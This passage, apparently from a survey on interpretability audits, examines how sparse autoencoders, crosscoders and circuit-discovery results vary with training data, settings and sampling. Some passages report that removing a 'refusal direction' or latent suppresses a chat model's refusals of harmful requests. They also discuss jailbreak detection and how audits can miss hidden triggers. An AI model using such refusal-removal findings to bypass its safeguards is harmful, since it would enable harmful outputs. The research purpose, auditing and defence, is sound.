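Sparsity can also affect an audit's conclusion when two dictionaries have the same L0. An auditor might want to know which concepts a model acquired when it was trained as a chat assistant. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns a single dictionary for both the original (base) model and the chat model. Each latent has one activation but two decoder vectors, one for each model. If the base model's vector is close to zero, the latent seems to represent something that only the chat model has.

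Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that an L1 penalty can produce such latents for concepts that both models share. The penalty multiplies a latent's activation by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, which causes errors in two ways.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the penalty has a weight of 1. For each model, training sets the contribution $u$ to minimise $(s-u)^2+u$, where $s$ is the true strength. The best value is $s-0.5$, or zero if that is negative. The chat contribution is 1.5 and the base contribution is zero, so the concept looks new in the chat model even though the base model also has it.

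A crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two latents. The L1 penalty is the same for one latent with decoder vectors of length 1 in both models as for two latents that each have a vector of length 1 in only one model. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and the crosscoder may report one concept as two, a "chat-only" concept and a "base-only" concept. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1. BatchTopK discourages this because it limits the number of active latents, and a split concept uses two instead of one.

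They trained both kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with an L0 of 100. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, defined as those whose base vector was at most a fifth as long as their chat vector. To test each latent, they found the scale at which its chat direction best fitted the base model's activations, and divided it by the scale that best fitted the chat model's. A ratio near zero means that the concept is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near one means that both models have it equally. They also applied the test separately to what the crosscoder had reconstructed and what it had missed, to tell which of the two errors had occurred.

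Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were not genuinely specific to the chat model. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, but Minder and colleagues found more genuinely specific ones among them than among the L1 crosscoder's. Some of these represented false information, personal questions and different reasons for refusing a request.

An auditor who relied on the L1 crosscoder would have concluded that chat training introduced many concepts that were already in the base model. Repeating the analysis with new seeds would probably not have revealed the mistake, because every run uses the same penalty. L1 crosscoders that another group trained independently showed similar effects.

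## Changing the text the dictionary is trained on

An SAE learns only from the activations that its training text produces. Two auditors can use the same model, seed and settings and still get different dictionaries if one feeds the model web pages and the other feeds it conversations.

### Two dictionaries and one refusal direction

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this on a chat model's refusals of harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found a "refusal direction", the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model much more likely to comply. Researchers therefore know a meaningful direction before they train the dictionary, which is rare in this field.

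Kissane and colleagues trained two ReLU SAEs on a middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 latents, identical settings and 400 million tokens of text. One used the Pile and the other LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with various chat models. The researchers put both texts into Qwen's chat format, so formatting alone cannot explain the results. Here "loss recovered" is the share of the model's predictive ability that survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

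| Trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |

Each dictionary does better on its own kind of text, but the Pile dictionary's scores on chat are hardly alarming.

The refusal direction separates the two much more clearly. Kissane and colleagues computed it from 64 pairs of instructions, then computed it again from the SAE's reconstructions. The SAE's constant term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves a weighted sum of decoder vectors:

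$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \mu_i d_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is latent $i$'s average activation on the harmful instructions minus its average on the harmless ones. The researchers kept the $k$ latents with the largest $\mu_i$ in absolute value, refitted their weights to the true direction, and measured the remaining error. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to get a lower error than a single latent from the chat dictionary.

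The chat dictionary's top latents were also easier to interpret than the Pile dictionary's. The first fires at the end of harmful requests, the second mostly at the end of sexual ones, and the third at the end of harmless instructions. In the Pile dictionary, the top latent often fires at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second fires on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Kissane and colleagues call these interpretations shallow, and they took all the examples from chat data.

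They then took the latent closest to the refusal direction in each dictionary and removed it from every layer and token while the model answered 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat dictionary's latent suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction. Removing the Pile dictionary's latent worked less well. That latent seems to represent mentions of harm in general, and it fires on words such as "bomb". An auditor using the chat dictionary could report that one feature controls whether this model refuses, but might conclude from the Pile dictionary that no single feature does.

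The amount of text does not explain the difference. An SAE trained on just the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, still reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE. Kissane and colleagues also trained a pair of SAEs on the base model, which is Qwen before chat training. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. The training text therefore mattered more here than which model the activations came from.

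The study covers one small model and one SAE design, and the researchers trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, so they did not test the effect of the seed. In principle, the Pile dictionary could lack a refusal latent because of an unlucky seed. That seems unlikely, since ReLU SAEs are among the more reproducible designs and training on conversations also gave better results with the base model's activations.

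### Chat data helps only part of the way

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a less encouraging result in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with kinds of jailbreak (wording meant to get around a refusal) absent from the training examples. DeepMind had trained Gemma Scope's chat-model SAEs on ordinary web-style text formatted as user prompts, with no model replies, and the team suspected that these SAEs had missed features specific to chat.

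Training new SAEs entirely on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones on it helped by about the same amount, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to a linear probe trained on labelled activations. Mixing the probes' refusal prompts into the fine-tuning text made no significant difference. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE was losing information about harmful intent that was in those activations.

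Kissane and colleagues asked whether a dictionary contains one known direction, while Smith and colleagues needed latents that would still work on new jailbreaks. Training on better text improved both results, but the dictionary still did not capture all of the model's information about harm.

### Is text a bigger factor than the seed?

An informal study posted on the forum LessWrong changed one factor at a time in SAEs for GPT-2 small and counted the latents that had a match. These are the results for dictionaries based on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, except that the first row covers several pairs of texts:

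| What changed | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Training text | 6–29% |
| Sparsity ($k$ of 16, 32 or 64) | 43–56% |
| SAE type | 54–60% |
| Seed, with 12,288 latents | 55% |
| Size (share of the smaller dictionary found in the larger) | 73–89% |

Training text ranks as the most important factor, but the ranking depends on how much the experimenter changes each factor. The lowest overlap, 6 per cent, is between dictionaries trained on web text and on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic children's stories, which is a much bigger change than doubling $k$. Comparisons between ordinary text collections are more useful for auditors. The overlap was 24 per cent for OpenWebText and RedPajama, and 29 per cent for the Pile and RedPajama, about half the figure for a change of seed. The runs on different text apparently also shared a seed, which should have raised their overlap.

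The evidence is limited, however, because it comes from one old model, the factor comparisons use one layer, and most rows use only a few pairs of dictionaries. The study also used the looser nearest-neighbour matching. In a follow-up, SAEs trained on one web collection reconstructed activations from another fairly well, although the errors were two to three times larger than on their own text. Two dictionaries can therefore share few latents and still capture much of the same information.

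### Text written by the model itself

If outside text distorts the dictionary, the model can generate the training text instead. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, argue that SAEs become unstable when their training text includes material that the model never learned to handle. They gave each model only the start-of-text token, let it generate freely, and trained TopK SAEs on the output. For each model and training text, they trained two SAEs with different seeds and matched their decoder vectors one to one, with the usual threshold of 0.7.

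The first comparison was between the model's own text and three sets of instructions and answers, using Pythia models that had never been trained to follow instructions. On Pythia 2.8B, dictionaries trained with different seeds shared 29 per cent of their latents when trained on the model's own text, 22 per cent when trained on either of two instruction sets, and 13 per cent when trained on the third, FLAN. On Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text gave 71.5 per cent, barely more than the first two sets (71.4 and 71.3 per cent), and only FLAN was clearly lower, at 61 per cent.

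The advantage did not extend to ordinary web text:

| Model | Own text | Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Dictionaries trained on the model's own text scored lower than those trained on the Pile for all five models, and lower than those trained on FineWeb for four. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is already varied enough to cover what these models have learned, and that the text the models generate is too narrow. For example, the first tokens of Gemma's generated texts covered only 0.4 per cent of its vocabulary.

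Each percentage comes from a single pair of seeds, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Overlap varies far more between models than between texts, and some of that variation may be due to short training. Cho and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens for most models and 150 million for Llama 3.1 8B, and they lowered the learning rate for the larger models. Overlap between seeds keeps rising long after that many tokens, so a text that only sped up training would also look more stable. Paulo and Belrose found 30 per cent overlap on a Llama model of the same size, but with a much larger dictionary and a stricter matching rule.

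The method has other advantages. Cho and colleagues count a latent as "fake" if it fires on more than 10 per cent of random-token input, and their SAEs had fewer fake latents than the web-text SAEs on five of seven models. Classifiers trained on their SAEs also beat those trained on the web-text SAEs in 12 of 18 comparisons. But Cho and colleagues did not examine whether individual latents were interpretable. An audit using this method could also miss behaviour that appears only after a particular prompt. The model will seldom write that prompt unasked, so the text it generates may never show the behaviour.

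### One hundredth of the data

The amount of text also affects which latents a dictionary learns. The dictionaries that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 to 50 million tokens shared few latents with their reference dictionary, which was trained on 500 million, but did nearly as well on most standard benchmarks.

Ghosh and colleagues streamed FineWeb through the model and kept 1, 5 or 10 per cent of each new pool of activations. They chose these either at random or by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen, to get a varied set. The table gives average differences on Gemma 2 2B. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and higher scores are better:

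| Score | 500M minus 5M, ReLU | 500M minus 5M, BatchTopK | Varied minus random at 5M, ReLU | Varied minus random at 5M, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | +0.005* | +0.007* | −0.020* | −0.023* |
| Reading a concept from one latent | +0.018* | −0.022 | −0.016* | −0.013 |
| Quality of latent descriptions | +0.020* | +0.032* | +0.006* | +0.026 |
| Freedom from absorption | −0.098* | −0.032 | −0.011 | −0.010 |
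| Removing a misleading correlation | +0.007 | −0.055 | −0.064* | −0.090* |
| Affecting one class only | +0.001* | −0.023 | −0.006* | −0.022* |
| Changing one attribute only | +0.016 | +0.024* | −0.012 | −0.029* |
| Unlearning a topic | +0.009 | +0.060 | +0.016 | +0.022 |

Training on 100 times as much text improved loss recovered by less than one percentage point. At 50 million tokens, the only remaining significant differences were in loss recovered and absorption for ReLU, and in unlearning for BatchTopK. The BatchTopK results need some caution because Ghosh and colleagues trained these SAEs in only four configurations on Gemma. With so few configurations, a difference as large as 0.060 in unlearning is not significant, but this does not show that the scores are equal.

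Absorption got worse with more training data, so auditors face a tradeoff. A longer run makes latents more likely to recur but leaves more gaps in what the general ones detect.

The choice of activations to keep could matter more than the number kept. At 5 million tokens, choosing a varied set instead of a random one reduced loss recovered by three to four times as much as discarding 99 per cent of the data at random. The varied set over-represents long activation vectors, with an average length 29 per cent above that of the full stream, so the SAE trains on an unrepresentative sample. Its latents nevertheless got better automatic descriptions in 79 per cent of comparisons across all models and designs. Two auditors with the same text and the same token budget could therefore rank the two dictionaries in opposite orders, depending on whether they value reconstruction or readable latents.

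Unlike the benchmark scores, agreement on individual latents rose steadily with the amount of data in every case tested. On Pythia 160M, BatchTopK SAEs shared 2 per cent of their latents with the reference at 5 million tokens and 15 per cent at 50 million. On Qwen3 8B, the figures were 1 and 18 per cent. ReLU SAEs shared more, about 30 per cent on both models at 50 million tokens.

Ghosh and colleagues also report a weaker kind of agreement. At 5 million tokens on Gemma, the encoder and decoder vectors of 67 per cent of BatchTopK latents each matched the same latent in the reference, even though matched decoder vectors had an average cosine of only 0.45. They take this as a sign that recognisable counterparts emerge early, but the agreement could also be left over from the starting weights, which the runs very likely shared.

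It is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the data. The main comparison has no second 500-million-token run to show how much two full runs agree. The paper also says that the number of training steps is the same for every budget and that each selected activation is used once. These statements conflict, because with batches of 2,048, one pass over 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps and one pass over 500 million takes about 244,000. If the runs with smaller budgets did stop that early, some of the effect attributed to less data comes from less training.

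### What the training text leaves out

The refusal latent was probably missing from the Pile dictionary because harmful instructions are rare there, although harmful text is not. Kissane and colleagues give this explanation, and it follows from how SAEs are trained. If a latent lowers the reconstruction error by $g$ whenever its concept occurs, and the concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the latent lowers the average error by $pg$. If harmful instructions made up one token in 1,000 of the chat data and one in 100,000 of the web text, the same latent would lower the average error 100 times as much on the chat data. Because the number of latents is limited, training on the web text would favor a latent for a more common concept.

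The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the content auditors worry about most. A phrase that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear in about five of the 244,000 batches of a 500-million-token run. If it never appears, a latent for it would not reduce the training loss. The model may still represent the phrase and act on it. When the phrase does come up, the SAE will approximate it with more general latents and leave the rest in the reconstruction error. Not finding a latent for a weapons recipe or a secret trigger is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the feature, and weaker still if the auditor does not know whether the SAE's training text contained any examples.

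Auditors who know what they are looking for can add examples of it to the training text, but they can't do this for a behaviour nobody has thought of. Kissane and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bricken and others in which extra synthetic text about bioweapons gave the SAE more latents on that subject and improved classifiers built on them. Adding too much may increase feature splitting. One commenter on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* guessed that a very narrow training set would have this effect because the SAE would have spare latents for niche combinations of a few concepts.

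## Circuits found with different data samples and settings

To learn which parts of a model produce a given answer, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. An SAE's dictionary does not show this, because it only lists parts of the model's activations. Most of the methods below work on components the model already has, so they have no dictionary to train and no training seed to vary. The resulting circuit still depends heavily on the analyst's prompts and settings.

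### From two prompts to a circuit

Circuit discovery treats the model as a graph. The nodes are MLPs and attention heads (the units that move information between tokens), and an edge connects one node to a later node that reads its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. A common test is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to" with "Mary". The analyst proceeds as follows:

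1. Run the model on this clean prompt, and on a corrupted prompt in which a third name replaces the second "John". Without the repeated name, the model has little reason to prefer "Mary" to "John".
2. Run the clean prompt again, but give one edge the value it had on the corrupted prompt. This is called patching.
3. Score the edge by how much the patch changes the output, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" (a logit is the raw score behind a token's probability).
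4. Do this for every edge, and average each edge's scores over many pairs of prompts.
5. Keep the edges with the largest averages, and drop any that no longer lead anywhere.

The analyst tests the circuit by patching every edge outside it at once. If the model still behaves as before, the circuit is faithful.

Exact scores take two runs per edge and prompt, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts on GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates them all from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the estimate for an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ as

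$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient on the clean prompt, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the input to $v$.

The estimate is poor when the gradient on the clean prompt differs greatly from the average gradient between the two prompts. Suppose the output rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat, and the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average gradient is 0.4 and the estimated change is −0.8, much closer to the true change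 of −1.

### A hundred samples of the same prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much circuits change when this procedure is repeated with different data or settings. It covers GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks are indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model must predict a later end year for a war that began in, for example, 1741.

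For the bootstrap test, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so that each repeats some prompts and omits others. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 15, they have 25 distinct edges in total and their Jaccard index is 0.6, although each circuit contains three quarters of the other's edges. Two random 20-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would almost never share an edge, so the index expected by chance is close to zero.

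The instability starts with the edge scores, which vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for GPT-2 on two of the tasks, and the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. An edge can therefore matter a lot for one sentence and much less for another of the same kind. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to the variation already present in the model.

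Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 1,000 prompts is uncertain by only about 3 per cent. But a small change in an edge's score can still change the circuit if it moves the edge across the cut-off. Losing one edge can also disconnect others, which the analyst then drops too. Méloux and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the model's own variation from noise in the estimates.

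Some of the noise is avoidable. EAP-IG gives every point between the prompts the same weight, even where the activation hardly moves. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, the resulting circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, with comparable faithfulness.

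Méloux and colleagues also tried new datasets for the same task and paraphrased prompts. These are the average Jaccard indices:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New dataset | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
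| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The bootstrap average is 0.56, but this includes GPT-2's agreement circuit, which has a single edge and never changes. Without it, the average is 0.50. At that value, two circuits of equal size share two thirds of their edges.

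Surprisingly, rewording the prompts changes the circuit less than resampling the original ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. However, the tests may not be comparable. Llama's indirect-object circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of prompts in the bootstrap runs, but on only about 15 per cent in the other two tests. Resampling should not make circuits that much worse, so something else in the set-up probably differed.

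Wording can also matter much more than these averages suggest. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt and compared sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Two auditors who wrote their own prompts for this behaviour could find circuits that share almost no edges. *Certified Circuits* (2026) likewise warns that replacing examples with others that have the same meaning can change a circuit substantially.

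### Seven settings, one model

Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and changed the settings. The table shows their results for Llama-Instruct. "Overlap" is the Jaccard index between a circuit and the median circuit for its task, which is one of the seven circuits. "Error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

| Settings | Greater-Than: edges | Overlap | Error | Indirect object: edges | Overlap | Error |
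|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, patching | 23 | 0.417 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.286 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG (activations), sum, patching | 17 | 0.098 | 0.20 | 12 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG, median, patching | 10 | 0.086 | 0.20 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG, sum, mean | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 | 7 | 0.182 | 0.72 |
| EAP-IG, sum, mean by position | 33 | 0.298 | 0.41 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.82 |
| EAP-IG, sum, patching | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 | 7 | 0.182 | 0.69 |
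| Clean-corrupted, sum, patching | 16 | 0.419 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.071 | 0.69 |

"Sum" and "median" are ways of combining scores across prompts. "Patching" inserts activations from the corrupted prompt, while "mean" inserts an average activation. The activations version of EAP-IG interpolates between activations instead of inputs. The clean-corrupted method uses gradients only at the two endpoints.

The lowest overlap on Greater-Than was 0.086, between a circuit with 10 edges and one with 28 that shared 3 of their 35 distinct edges. Because of their difference in size, their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. On the indirect-object task, an overlap of 0.071 corresponds to one shared edge out of 14. Subject–verb agreement was less sensitive, with overlaps of at least 0.53.

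Six of the seven Greater-Than circuits have practically the same error, so an auditor can't use this test to choose among those six. The indirect-object result is less informative because the circuits are equally poor explanations. Their error of 0.69 means that they disagree with the model on more than two thirds of prompts. GPT-2 is a better example on the same task. Its circuits with 5 and 20 edges had errors of 0.10 and 0.11 but shared only one edge. The results for these settings don't include a score for an empty circuit, which would show how demanding the test is.

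### Many explanations that pass

If circuits are not identifiable, one would expect to find different circuits that are equally faithful. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits in this network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own.

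Each circuit also had 536 valid interpretations on average. "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" are different algorithms for computing XOR, and the neurons' activations often fitted more than one algorithm. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could implement them. They found that 159 ways of mapping an algorithm onto neurons passed a causal test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

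As the toy networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so these results do not establish how many explanations a language model's behaviour has.

Unlimited data would eliminate sampling noise but not non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues' 2026 paper notes that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it. The gain from Wu and colleagues' better scoring suggests that at least part of the instability is noise. The 2025 paper also considers whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that lets people predict and control the model may be good enough for many purposes.

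### The faithfulness score has settings too

Faithfulness scores depend on how they are measured, which makes it difficult to settle disagreements by choosing the most faithful circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the best-known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, which Wang and colleagues had described in 2023. In the original test, the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied whether they replaced nodes or edges, which values they inserted and at which tokens. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero.

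A circuit's score also depends on whether results are averaged across prompts before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80 per cent, but averaging the two percentages, 50 and 200, gives 125 per cent. On single prompts, Miller and colleagues saw scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Wu and colleagues regard such extremes as largely benign, because they usually occur when the model's own effect, which the score divides by, is close to zero.

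Other differences reflect a choice about what the circuit should explain. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Because the positions are the same in the clean and corrupted inputs, patching in the edge's value from the corrupted input changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the edge out. Setting the edge to zero destroys the position information, so under that method the edge belongs in the circuit. Three discovery algorithms that had seemed to fail on this kind of model recovered the reference circuit perfectly once it was defined using the same kind of replacement as the algorithms.

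Similarly, two rows of the settings table give the same six-edge circuit for indirect objects, but its error is 0.69 in one row and 0.82 in the other, presumably because the test inserted different values outside the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Some tests keep every outgoing edge of a node in the circuit instead of only the selected ones, and this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

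### Do the circuits agree on what matters?

The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so changes among minor edges can hide agreement about the main components. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their data partly support it. The lowest non-zero overlap in their settings results is 0.016, between two indirect-object circuits for Llama with 7 and 448 edges. At those sizes, 0.016 means that the large circuit contains all seven edges of the small one. This explanation does not fit GPT-2's 5-edge circuit, which shares only one edge with the 20-edge one.

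Their largest experiment varied many settings at once and produced 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2. Together, the circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 edges, so the choice of edges is far from random. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which also varied the analyst's choices, likewise found circuits more stable than random ones of the same size. But only four edges appeared in more than 80 per cent of the 330 circuits, and the fiftieth most common edge appeared in 49 per cent.

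There is more agreement about attention heads. The 50 most common edges involve just 12 of GPT-2's 144 heads, and each of these heads appears in at least half of the circuits. One head in layer 9 appears in at least 84 per cent of them. Two auditors would probably both name that head, but they could easily disagree about what feeds into it. The same 50 edges involve all 12 MLPs, so an auditor learns little from which MLPs appear.

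Circuits that share many components can still differ in faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG both recovered most of the nodes in reference circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful.

Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits do the same job. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, changing only how common the copied tokens were in Pythia's training text. The circuits differed, but edges found only for rare tokens generally helped with common ones too, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared across most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuit's performance. As a control, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests correctly showed that the two circuits worked differently.

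This is good evidence that circuits with low overlap can share a mechanism, at least for simple copying. The same may not be true for Wu and colleagues' sentence templates. In one example, they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, but the model shifted towards singular verbs. An auditor would have to test each circuit on the other's prompts before concluding that the two are equivalent.

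### Reporting how stable a circuit is

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers rerun the analysis on at least 100 bootstrap samples and report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index exceeds 0.8. Researchers should also justify their settings, test alternatives and disclose any finding that appears under only one combination of settings. They should also vary the corruption applied to the inputs. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted GPT-2's inputs with random noise, the circuit changed with the amount of noise, and overlap varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2.

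Of the eight combinations of task and model in the bootstrap results, only GPT-2's one-edge agreement circuit passes the 0.8 threshold. The threshold is useful only alongside a test of faithfulness, because a stable circuit can still be wrong. With new datasets, Llama's agreement circuits had an average overlap of 0.80 but disagreed with the full model on 77 per cent of prompts.

An auditor could also report how often each edge appears instead of choosing one circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) sorts edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear across settings, and Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select. For Greater-Than in GPT-2, a cut-off of 80 per cent would leave four edges, and the auditor would still have to test whether they can reproduce the behaviour.

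## Two analysts, one model: do they reach the same statement?

Unstable circuits would matter less to an audit if every analyst drew the same conclusion from them. Researchers have tested whether analysts agree in two ways. Ajay Pravin Mahale repeated one circuit analysis under thousands of settings and counted how often the resulting statement about the model changed. Others planted a hidden behaviour in a model and counted how many people or AI agents found it.

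### A fixed rule from circuit to statement

Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) starts from the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers the system's general logic. A provider could base its description of that logic on a circuit. Mahale asks whether a second competent analyst, using the same model and tool, would file a compatible description.

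The model is GPT-2 small and the task is indirect object identification. Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from published code:

- the method of scoring edges (seven options)
- what replaces the activations outside the circuit (seven)
- how to corrupt the prompts (four, for the five replacement methods that use corrupted prompts)
- the measure of the circuit's performance (four)
- the threshold on that measure (three)
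- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the seed, which here only selects the sample of prompts (five)

This makes 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One scoring method crashed every time because of an error in the library's code. Mahale left the error in place, since the study tested the library as published, and continued with the remaining 15,840 specifications.

Mahale used a short program to turn each circuit into words, because a person or a language model would have added variation through the wording. The program was finalized before the main experiment. Its statement for the person who oversees the AI system gives the band of layers that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. A circuit with ten edges, mostly in the last layers, becomes "late layers, sparse". A finer version adds the part of the input that matters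 most, and a coarser one gives only the layers. People affected by the system's decisions get a separate statement, which starts with the input.

### Three pairs in four disagree

A threshold rule set the size of each circuit, from 10 to 10,000 edges. For 8,279 specifications no circuit passed, so there was no statement to compare. The other 7,561 produced nine different statements:

| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
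|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

Mahale's main result is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications drawn at random lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications lead to statement $c$, the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Pairs of settings disagreed 73.2 per cent of the time, close to the rule's maximum of about 89 per cent, which would occur if all nine statements were equally common.

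Mahale also proposed that a statement is fit to file only if at least 80 per cent of the specifications lead to it (or 90 or 95 per cent, for a stricter regulator). The most common statement reached 41.1 per cent. Vaguer wording raised the share, but not to 80 per cent. The coarsest statement for affected people has only two possible versions, and 73 per cent of the specifications led to the more common one.

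A regulator might hope to solve this by prescribing the most influential setting. Mahale calculated the flip rate that remains when both analysts must use the same option for one setting:

| Setting held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Performance measure | 59.4% |
| Replacement method | 70.1% |
| Edge-scoring method | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Prompt corruption | 70.9% |
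| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The circuit and the statement are most sensitive to different settings. The combination of replacement method and prompt corruption accounts for 79 per cent of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the performance measure accounts for less than 1 per cent. But fixing the performance measure reduces disagreement between statements by fourteen percentage points, compared with only three for fixing the replacement method. A regulator who looked only at circuits would therefore miss the benefit of standardising the performance measure.

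### Large circuits and small ones

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges lead to the same statement, almost certainly "early layers, distributed", in which case they account for 87 per cent of its occurrences. Another 2,492 circuits have only ten edges.

Of the two most common statements, one attributes the behaviour to early layers and the other to late layers. Mahale argues that they therefore contradict each other. This seems too strong, because a small core in the late layers could be part of a large circuit whose components are mostly early. Both analysts would then be describing the same mechanism at different levels of detail. But a reader of the two filings could not tell this, so the disagreement is still a practical problem.

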